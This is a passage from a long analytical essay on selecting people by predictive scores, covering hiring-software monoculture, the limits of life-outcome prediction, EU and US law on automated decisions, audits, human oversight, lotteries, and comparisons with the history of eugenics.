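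*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured shared rejection using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened people with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. A model trained to distinguish current employees in a role from other players then recommended or rejected each applicant. On average, the models rejected 41.8 percent.

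Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Some employers shared exactly the same model, with 42 models shared in this way, so applying to another employer with the same model did not give an applicant a new chance. The company also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them throughout that time.

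Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs, and within a realistic range they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

Some of this agreement may be justified, since employers looking for similar qualities should often reject the same people. The researchers argue that the excess agreement comes from having a single vendor, because they found no such excess in companies' responses to the fictitious résumés that Kline, Rose and Walters sent out. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the three economists had made the résumés about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones.

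*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If firms with a shared ranking take turns hiring from the people who remain, and there are jobs for 90 percent of applicants, only the bottom 10 percent go without. This holds when firms have to fill their jobs, but pymetrics recommended people by a fixed cutoff. Even with a shared ranking, the same people would be at the bottom each time they looked for work, whereas if firms evaluated applicants separately, who missed out would vary more.

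Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the idea of monoculture to different systems that share training data or an underlying model. Ten hiring products could all send résumés to the same language model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable.

### How well anyone can predict a life

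Many selection systems depend on predicting a person's future. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, researchers competed to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. They had data on more than 4,200 families from the child's birth to age nine. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would be laid off, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

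The contest covered only six outcomes, so its organizers might have picked unusually difficult ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the predictions were no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). For the median outcome, training all these models improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with one variable.

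An R² of 0.03 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places, a score that weak would admit about 160 of the best 1,000, while a lottery would admit 100.

Cantrell and colleagues studied only 2,121 families, made predictions six years ahead, and did not test some of the newest methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that avoided several of these limits. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, and some of them could train models on government records of about four million people. The best model using those records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but 45 percent of the people it predicted would have one did not. A language model adapted to life histories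 did slightly worse than a conventional method.

A much smaller survey gave better results, mainly because it recorded whether people intended to have children. The best survey model scored 0.76 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64.

More data will probably not help much, because the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people. Sivak and colleagues estimated that, because of chance in conception and pregnancy, even a model given all other relevant information would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. Better methods could still bring scores closer to that limit, but other outcomes also depend on chance events, such as a factory closing or a car accident.

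The contest also showed that models with different software can make the same errors. The five best models using government records all missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. If five models as good as the best one had made their mistakes independently, all five would have missed the same people in only about 0.6 percent of cases. Some of the 21 percent were presumably unpredictable from the records, so a sixth model would not have helped them.

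Newer systems make predictions easier to request. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents a language model, trained on life histories, that researchers can ask to "generate all events until retirement". A complete, plausible biography may look more certain than a score of 0.03, even if nobody can predict the events in it.

### Whether better predictions would make selection safer

Much of the harm in the historical cases fell on people the experts had misjudged, such as the young Swedes who were sterilized and later found to have normal intelligence. A more accurate test would have spared many of them. Better prediction also helps when places really are scarce, because more places go to the people who would do best.

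But an institution can predict correctly and still act wrongly. The T4 killings would have been just as wrong if the assessors had known exactly how much work each patient could do. Selecting patients by a perfect forecast of medical costs would still have passed over sick people whose costs were low because they had trouble getting to a doctor. T. H. Morgan attacked the evidence for inherited feeble-mindedness, but an opponent of eugenics who relied only on that argument would have had none left if the evidence had improved.

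Greater accuracy could also make individual decisions harder to challenge. If a score is right 99 times in 100, an official will tend to assume it is right about the person appealing. As employers' scores for the same quality become more accurate, they also agree more closely, so rejected applicants have fewer places to try. With perfect scores, the ten employers in the example would all reject the same half of the applicants, even if each had built its own model.

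Greater accuracy makes selection safer when an institution has a fair reason to choose and the main danger is choosing wrongly, but it doesn't protect people from a bad criterion or from a consequence that nobody should suffer. Most long-range predictions about people's lives are still so inaccurate that the more immediate risk is that institutions will trust them too much.

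## Laws and methods meant to limit selection by score

Carrie Buck had a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal to the US Supreme Court, but Virginia still sterilized her. Current laws on selection by score also provide for hearings, as well as reasons for decisions, bans, audits and documentation, but some of these laws protect people much better than others. Some researchers would go further and have institutions stop ranking people by predictions, or draw lots among people with close scores.

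### Europe's ban and its postponed rules

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and governments. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behavior or personal traits, if the rating leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city could not use AI to rank families for nursery places by their library fines. But an employer may still score résumés for a job, and a benefits office may score applications for errors, because in those cases the data are relevant to the decision. The ban therefore applies to few of the systems that institutions use.

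Most of those systems fall under the act's rules for "high-risk" AI, which cover hiring, education, credit, public benefits, migration and asylum. Developers must examine their training data, document the system, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Employers and authorities must tell people when they use such a system on them, and anyone it seriously affects can ask for an explanation. In most of these fields, developers certify their own compliance.

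These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, now apply from December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This should help because developers cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which.

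Even once the rules apply, they will miss some harmful systems. The act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European version of Australia's aged care algorithm would probably fall outside it. Developers can also claim an exemption for tools that only prepare a decision and do not profile anyone. A program that summarizes asylum interviews might qualify. The rules also mainly address whether a system is accurate, documented and supervised, and much less whether the quality it predicts is a fair reason to refuse someone a job or a benefit.

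### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by national law, but people can usually still demand that a human reconsider. For years companies could avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision, however closely that employee followed the computer's output.

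In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not explain in detail how it had weighed her data. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that if it accepted this argument, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. Judge Lin used similar reasoning when she allowed Derek Mobley's case against Workday to proceed.

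A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the scoring company could tell her how different data would have changed the result.

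These rulings give Europeans a good way to challenge credit scores that lenders follow almost automatically. It is less clear how they apply to a ranked list of job applicants. A recruiter who reads only the top of the list is surely drawing strongly on the ranking, but a company could argue that the recruiter was free to read further. Applicants also have to find out that a score exists before they can ask about it.

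### The four-fifths rule

Under American law, the legality of a selection method depends mostly on its results. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a power company could not require a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs to which neither was significantly related, because both requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers. This was illegal even if the company did not intend it.

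Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to decide which gaps between groups deserve attention. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. Four-fifths of the women's 60 percent rate is 48 percent. The men's rate is only 40 percent, which is a sign of possible discrimination against men under the rule.

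The first row of the table shows that example, and the other rows are invented to show where the rule goes wrong.

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | A's rate ÷ B's rate | Flagged? | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 0.67 | Yes | No (about 2%) |
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| 4,200 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.84 | No | No |
| 900 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 0.92 | No | No |

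In the second row, selecting one fewer person from group B would close the gap. In the third, the employer passes although 800 more people from group A would have been selected at group B's rate. In the last row, the employer rejects people from group A five times as often as people from group B (10 percent against 2 percent), yet the ratio of selection rates is still high. The federal guidelines therefore allow agencies to consider statistical significance too.

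If a plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a suspicious gap between groups, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller gap that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer has to defend the validity of its score only after the plaintiff has shown a gap, so it never has to defend a test that produces no such gap, even if the test measures nothing.

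### Washington's retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Within a month, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases. It also stopped funding state agencies that brought similar claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* reports that the agency planned to close almost all complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, leaving the people who had filed them to sue on their own.

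On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a legal argument for this retreat. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its lawyers told the EEOC that the commission's guidelines on selection procedures were unconstitutional. They argued that unequal results matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination, and that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are "presumptively job-related". An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful". The plaintiff would have to prove that another practice works just as well, taking cost into account, and produces a smaller gap.

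The memo makes a strong argument that an employer that fears being sued over unequal results may start choosing people by race to avoid them. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination. The memo also objects to the amount of documentation the guidelines list as essential, which a small company could hardly manage: 34 items for a study of whether a test predicts performance, 19 for a study of its content and 25 for a study of construct validity.

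But the memo's remedy does much more than simplify the paperwork. It presumes that a test is relevant to the job, which is what a validity study is supposed to find out. It is also aimed at hidden intent, although a trained model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, as Amazon's experimental résumé tool did with women. And rejected applicants would have to prove that a better method exists, when employers and vendors hold nearly all the data needed to do so.

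The memo does not bind judges or change the statute. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring these claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The memo does not address age discrimination, so it does not directly affect the age claims against Workday. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders called the memo "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers.

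The EEOC is meanwhile removing much of what employers and investigators used to detect bias:

- It has sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex.
- In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, which Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, describes as having set out best practices for employers.

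Employers may not gain much from this. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the guidelines also protected them, because an employer that validated a test in the approved way had a recognized defense. Without the guidelines, an employer can still be sued but has no official method for proving its case.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates, even unintentionally, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, let courts consider whether an employer tested its software for bias. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025. A national employer may therefore have to meet the strictest state's standard, but an applicant in a state without such rules depends on finding a lawyer.

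### New York City's missing audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first American law to require bias audits of hiring software. An independent auditor must test the tool every year and calculate selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the tool to pass the four-fifths rule, and the audit need not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

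For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does either. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

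An employer also has a reason not to publish a poor ratio, because doing so gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Failing to publish risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for each later one, though fines can accumulate daily. The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, and it received only two in the first two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

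The law failed largely because of how officials wrote and enforced it, so its record is weak evidence against audits themselves. Cities could require every employer to declare whether it uses such software and have inspectors choose which employers to examine.

### People who check the score

Both the AI Act and the GDPR rely on people to correct software's mistakes. Whether they do depends a good deal on what else they know about the case. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at about the same rate. When the AI strongly favored one race, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time. They were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional recruiters might be more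 careful. But the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little besides the AI's recommendation to guide them, and recruiters are often in the same position when applications are similar.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports better results from a real agency. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Nobody had told the staff, yet they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. A recruiter who sees a score beside a résumé can do this to some extent, but the three psychiatrists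 who marked each T4 form could not, because they had only the form.

People who override a score can add their own biases. In 2011, Kentucky told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail or give a reason for not doing so. Alex Albright reports in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

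Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2022). He argues that such policies can make things worse by making the use of faulty software seem acceptable. He wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that its overseers can catch its errors. The Pennsylvania study suggests that some agencies could meet this standard, but only if they give reviewers independent information and enough time to use it. Britain's Home Office, by contrast, makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject one.

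### The case against ranking by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that institutions should presume predictive optimization to be illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. They define it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it predicts applicants' first-year grades with machine learning and admits those with the best predictions. The term does not cover a college that admits everyone above a certain test score, or one whose software imitates past admissions officers.

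The researchers read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and examined eight of the most consequential in detail. They argue that the same seven problems affect all eight and that better engineering cannot remove them. Several of these problems also occur in selection for jobs, visas and welfare, including poor proxies, inaccurate forecasts and fairness measures that cannot all be satisfied.

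Their most original objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a school wants to help students who are likely to drop out. One student has a high risk score because her family is moving to another city, and another because he is failing mathematics. Tutoring might keep the second student in school but would not help the first. A risk score does not measure which students would benefit from the school's help. Past treatment can also distort a model's predictions. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for asthma patients because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have withheld the care that kept them well.

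A tool can also perform far worse than its vendor advertises. Epic, a large health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that the tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not between 76 and 83 percent of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

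Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives are often worse. Officials who write rules may choose categories to satisfy an interest group and never test them, and human judgment is inconsistent and expensive. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, but answer that officials could test written rules too, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as complex models. Their answer is sound, but it does not show that predictions are always the worse choice. In Bo Cowgill's field experiment, a résumé model selected better employees than human screeners did. The objection about decisions also largely does not apply to the refugee placement program, which estimates how the same person would do in different places.

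It therefore seems right to make developers prove their case, since they have the data and applicants do not. A few systems would probably pass. But the paper's argument covers fewer systems than its title suggests. Amsterdam's Smart Check imitated investigators' past judgments, and Australia's aged care tool applies fixed rules, so neither fits the definition of predictive optimization, and people harmed by either would need a different argument.

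### Drawing lots

Institutions that have more good applicants than places can also leave part of the choice to chance. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that they often should. Many people have some claim to a scarce good, and a strict cutoff gives those just below it nothing, even though their claims are nearly as strong and the scores are uncertain. If other institutions use similar scores, the same people lose every time. A lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, and the institution can weight it in favor of people with stronger claims.

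A lottery among all applicants wastes the useful information in a score. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places, even a score that correlates only 0.3 with performance selects much better performers than such a lottery, and an employer would be right to refuse to use one. A partial lottery, which uses the score to decide the clear cases and draws lots among the rest, loses much less of this information.

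| Method | Best 1,000: admitted | Average performance above that of all applicants (standard deviations) | Chance for the person ranked 1,001st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the top 1,000 | about 216 | 0.53 | 0% |
| Admit the top 500, then draw 500 from the next 1,000 | about 210 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Draw 1,000 from the top 2,000 | about 186 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Draw 1,000 from everyone | about 100 | 0 | 10% |

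With the second method, the employer loses about six of its best applicants and 4 percent of the average gain, but hundreds of people whom the score can barely distinguish from those admitted under a strict cutoff get a fair chance. If ten employers used the same ranking with strict cutoffs, all of them would reject the applicant ranked 1,200th. If each held a separate draw of this kind instead, the chance of ten rejections would be 1 in 1,024.

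The case for lotteries gets weaker as scores become more accurate. If a score were perfect, randomly drawing 1,000 people from the top 2,000 would exclude about half of the best 1,000 by chance. A hospital that knows which of two patients will die without treatment should treat that patient rather than toss a coin. Lotteries make the most sense where predictions are weak, which includes much of hiring and nearly all long-range forecasts about people's lives.

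A lottery also cannot fix a bad criterion. If a hospital's score measures cost instead of illness, a draw among the highest scorers will still leave out many of the sickest patients. A weighted draw has the same problem, since its weights depend on a criterion too. The United States has long drawn lots for its H-1B visas for skilled workers when employers request more than the annual limit. Since February 2026, each worker has had between one and four entries, depending on how well the job pays for its occupation and region. A new graduate at the lowest wage level still has a chance, but the government now uses pay to measure which workers the country needs most.

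## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases range from a committee of seven people in Seattle to a dictatorship at war, but the same questions apply to all. The last two columns of the table show whether people could refuse or appeal, and what ended or limited each system.

| Case | Criterion | Proxy | Who made it acceptable | How it expanded | Refusal or appeal | What ended or limited it |
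|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilization, United States | Hereditary defect | IQ, conduct, poverty | Scientists, Supreme Court | To "unfit" parents and people on welfare | Hearings in some states, rarely useful | New administrators, civil rights pressure |
| National quotas, United States | Quality of immigrants | Country of birth | Eugenicists, Congress | Smaller quotas, earlier census | None | Congress, in 1965 |
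| Sterilization courts, Germany | Hereditary disease | Diagnosis, questionnaire, work record | Psychiatrists, judges | To abortions and marriage bans | Appeals, mostly lost | Labor shortage, then defeat |
| T4 killings, Germany | Incurability, inability to work | A form filled in by the institution | Doctors, Hitler's secret note | To camp prisoners | None | Protest, which stopped only the gassing |
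| Sterilization, Sweden | Heredity, fitness as a parent | Diagnosis, conduct | Parliament, Board of Medicine | To women seeking abortions | Refusal, often at a high price | Scandal, then a new law |
| Sterilization, Japan | "Inferior descendants" | Diagnosis | Doctors, the Diet | To non-hereditary conditions | Doctors could use force | Disability campaigners |
| Graduate mothers, Singapore | Children's inherited ability | Mother's education | Prime minister, citing twin studies | From general limits on births | Free to refuse | Voters |
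| Hiring software | Job performance | Résumé match, past hires | Vendors, audits | From sorting to rejecting | Applicants seldom know of the score | Lawsuits, state laws |
| Visa streaming, Britain | Risk | Nationality, past refusals | Home Office | Refusals led to more red ratings | Usually no appeal | Legal challenge |
| Express Entry, Canada | Economic success | Age, education, language | Government | To separate rounds for favored groups | Candidates can check their scores | Published rules |
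| Refugee placement | Early employment | Past refugees' jobs | Researchers, agencies | Little so far | Staff can change it | Few admissions |
| Embryo ranking | Health, IQ | Polygenic score | Companies, parents' freedom to choose | From single genes to IQ | Parents can refuse | Price, weak prediction |
| Dialysis committee, Seattle | Suitability, worth to others | Dependents, church work, income | Doctors | It did not | None | More machines, public money |
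| Hospital care score | Need | Predicted cost | Vendor, hospitals | To many hospitals | Patients may not know of it | Outside audit |
| Childcare checks, Netherlands | Inaccurate claims | Past cases, citizenship | Tax authority | From errors to fraud labels | Even staff could not see the reasons | Parliamentary inquiry |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Need for investigation | Investigators' past judgments | City, outside advisers | Ended as a pilot | Staff review | The city's own test |
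| Aged care tool, Australia | Need for help | Answers to set questions | Health department | Results became binding on assessors | Review on request | Ombudsman's criticism |
| Language models | Whatever the prompt names | Any text about the person | Fluent written reasons | To any task | Usually unaware | Little so far |

Scientific criticism ended very few of these systems. T. H. Morgan called the single-gene theory of feeble-mindedness "extravagant" in 1925, but American sterilizations peaked seven years later. Carl Brigham retracted his comparison of nationalities in 1930, but Congress kept the quotas for another 35 years. Sweden's Board of Medicine warned in 1948 that many cases were not hereditary, but left its old guidelines in force until 1975. New administrators, angry voters, lawsuits and public money did much more to end these systems. The two exceptions are recent. Amsterdam stopped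 Smart Check after its own pilot went badly, and the maker of the hospital score worked on a fairer version after outside researchers exposed the bias. In both cases, someone with access to the records tested the system properly, which rejected applicants can hardly ever do.

Officials changed their reasons for a practice more readily than the practice itself. California's busiest superintendent, Utah's legislature and Japan's Diet all stopped insisting that sterilization be justified by heredity, but the sterilizations continued. When a practice continues after its official reason is dropped, that reason was probably never the main one.

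Expansion was common but not inevitable. Seattle's committee dissolved once home dialysis freed enough beds. US immigration officials dropped their plan to predict "positive contributors" before anyone built the software. Refugee placement fits the pattern least, because it sorts people the country has already decided to admit, and most of them stand to gain.

Rights of appeal made little difference. Germany and North Carolina both held hearings and still sterilized large numbers of people. Canada's published rules may protect candidates better than an appeal would, though those candidates have less at stake than someone facing surgery.

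Elections helped only where the policy affected enough voters. Singapore's school priority annoyed ordinary families across the country, and it lasted about a year. Sweden and Japan were democracies too, but their laws mainly affected people who were poor, disabled or living in institutions, and most voters had nothing to fear from the laws.

### The argument from history

People who cite eugenics as a warning about AI usually rely on something like the following premises:

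1. Vague criteria absorb the prejudices of the people who apply them.
2. Expert endorsement shields the resulting system from challenge.
3. Cheap administration invites institutions to use the system more widely.
4. AI strengthens all three tendencies.

If these hold, institutions that select people with AI will probably repeat some of the old mistakes, and on a larger scale.

The diagnosis of feeble-mindedness is good evidence that vague criteria let in prejudice, because doctors based it on low test scores, poverty, truancy and evenings at dance halls. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) explain that intelligence is open to this because it is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, meaning that calling someone intelligent praises them as well as describing them. Some psychologists have tried to remove the praise with a statistical definition, Spearman's *g*, the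 hidden factor that would explain why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide which later achievements the score ought to predict. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make the same point about the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. Because nobody can design such a test without relying on values, they want designers to state theirs openly.

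Precise criteria can carry just as much prejudice. "Two percent of the residents counted in 1890" is an exact rule, and Congress chose it because of whom it would keep out. A mother's university degree and an applicant's nationality are also clear criteria. But people can see what they are objecting to when a rule is precise and the government publishes it. Singapore published its rule, and Britain did not.

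Expert endorsement protected sterilization in the United States and Germany, and AI can give very weak research the same kind of authority. The historian Edward Higgs, writing in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), recalls a 2016 paper by two researchers in China who said their software could recognize criminals' faces. They had trained it on police photographs of convicts and web pictures of other people. Two American critics pointed out that the convicts looked glum and the others cheerful, so the researchers had built a "smile detector".

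*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) collects further examples, including programs that are supposed to detect personality, political views or "human abnormality" from a face. Sublime compares them to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character by appearance. The comparison is apt for these programs but less convincing for tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, which he classes as "social astrology", because past convictions do predict new ones to some extent.

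Experts have opposed selection systems as well as endorsed them. Fifty-four of them wrote against the American plan to predict who would be a good citizen. The main professional bodies oppose the sale of polygenic embryo scores, but companies still sell them. The Dutch tax authority didn't need famous scientists to endorse its model, because hardly anyone outside could see it. Endorsement seems to protect a system best when the people in charge hear only from its supporters. Carrie Buck's lawyer, for example, called no witnesses, so the court heard only those who testified for her sterilization.

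Some systems spread partly because they were quick or cheap to run. T4's assessors could not have judged so many patients if they had examined them. Sublime expects AI risk assessment in the courts to grow because it costs less than human staff and its makers promise high accuracy. Yet pressure from above often mattered as much, as in Japan and the Netherlands.

The resources needed to carry out a decision also matter. In 1934 German courts ordered sterilizations almost twice as fast as surgeons could perform them, because every operation needed a surgeon and a bed. An employer can reject a million applicants at almost no cost. Each rejection does far less harm than a sterilization, but no comparable shortage slows rejections down.

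AI makes selection cheaper, and it probably makes vague criteria easier to use. A manager can ask a language model to rate applicants for "culture fit" and get a number for each of them without deciding what the term means. It is less clear whether AI adds to the authority of experts. Applicants, reporters and courts have challenged AI selection within a few years of its introduction, and software also makes criticism easier. Researchers have tested language models with thousands of matched applications, an experiment that nobody could have run on California's superintendents. They could do this because the models were available to anyone, whereas Workday's own bias tests are privileged.

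The premises are therefore fairly well supported as tendencies, though the claim about expert authority has the weakest support. They cannot be used to predict how much harm will follow, because that depends mostly on what an institution is allowed to do to the people it selects. Doctors in Sweden and Germany made similar diagnoses, but only the German state went on to kill patients.

### Objections to the comparison

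Eugenicists tried to change who had children, and of today's systems only embryo ranking does that. An employer who rejects a résumé has no interest in the applicant's descendants. If heredity and reproduction were the defining features of eugenics, the comparison with hiring software misses them.

The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus (2026) defines eugenic thinking as assigning different value to human lives by heritable traits, disability, race or a social ranking of "fitness", and turning that judgment into advantage or disadvantage through policy. His definition does not mention reproduction. He accepts that a restrictive immigration policy may rest on economic or security concerns, but says it comes to resemble eugenics when its supporters claim that some group is degrading the nation's stock. The immigration quotas of 1924 meet this test, but a points system that rewards French speakers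 does not.

A critic of AI selection can accept that line and still learn from the old programs how proxies fail and how selection systems spread. But the history of those programs is not evidence that the people in charge of AI selection share their aims, and a critic who implies that they do needs separate evidence.

Coercion and the intent to harm are also mostly absent from AI selection. T4's doctors intended to kill their patients, and surgeons in California sterilized teenagers whose parents had refused consent. A software company usually wants its product to choose well. An employer that turns away good workers loses money, and a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere.

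Sweden is the best reply to the point about coercion, because officials there could make a patient's release depend on her consent to sterilization. Asylum seekers and people who need help to live at home depend on officials in a similar way, though nobody asks them to give up nearly as much. On intent, Lazarus argues that foreseeable harm counts morally even when policymakers meant well. His example is the American recommendation to vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B. Once officials narrow it to high-risk babies, they can expect to miss some whose mothers had poor access to screening, and those mothers are more often poor.

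This is a sound reason to hold institutions responsible for predictable errors, but those errors are not all equally bad. A hospital that buys a badly designed score does wrong, but a doctor who sterilizes a patient while pretending to remove her appendix does something much worse. Lazarus himself says that narrowing a vaccine recommendation is not equivalent to forced sterilization.

He also warns, in discussing genetic enhancement, that "markets can sort as effectively as states". This is true only under certain conditions, because competing employers give a rejected person other chances unless they all buy the same model.

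The history of eugenics supplies much of the evidence that people may select worse without software than with it. Sonoma sterilized far more people than Agnews under the same California law, partly because their superintendents held different opinions. A clerk who mechanically applied the usual IQ cutoff would have spared the boy and the girl at Sonoma described earlier. More recently, a Colombian's chance of asylum in Miami depended heavily on the judge, and one company's résumé model found better employees than its human screeners did.

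Consistency, though, would not have protected the 20-year-old in North Carolina who scored 62. A uniform rule helps people only when both the criterion and the consequence are fair, and otherwise it harms them reliably. Whether software improves on staff also depends on the system. Amsterdam compared its model with its staff and found that the model led to more investigations with hardly better results. Birhane (2021) argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that nobody can precisely predict complex human behavior, even in principle. That may be right, but an institution that has to choose needs only a better method than the one it has. Sometimes the need to choose disappears, as it did for American hospitals when Medicare began to pay for dialysis.

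Calling a practice "eugenics" can condemn it before anyone has described it. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Eugenics and AI*, an unfinished glossary entry, reasonably defines eugenic AI partly by the idea of ranking people according to supposed biological value. But the entry also finds echoes of eugenics in models that learn from discriminatory data and so rank some groups above others. By that standard, nearly every biased score is eugenic, and the word no longer distinguishes a résumé filter from a court that orders sterilizations.

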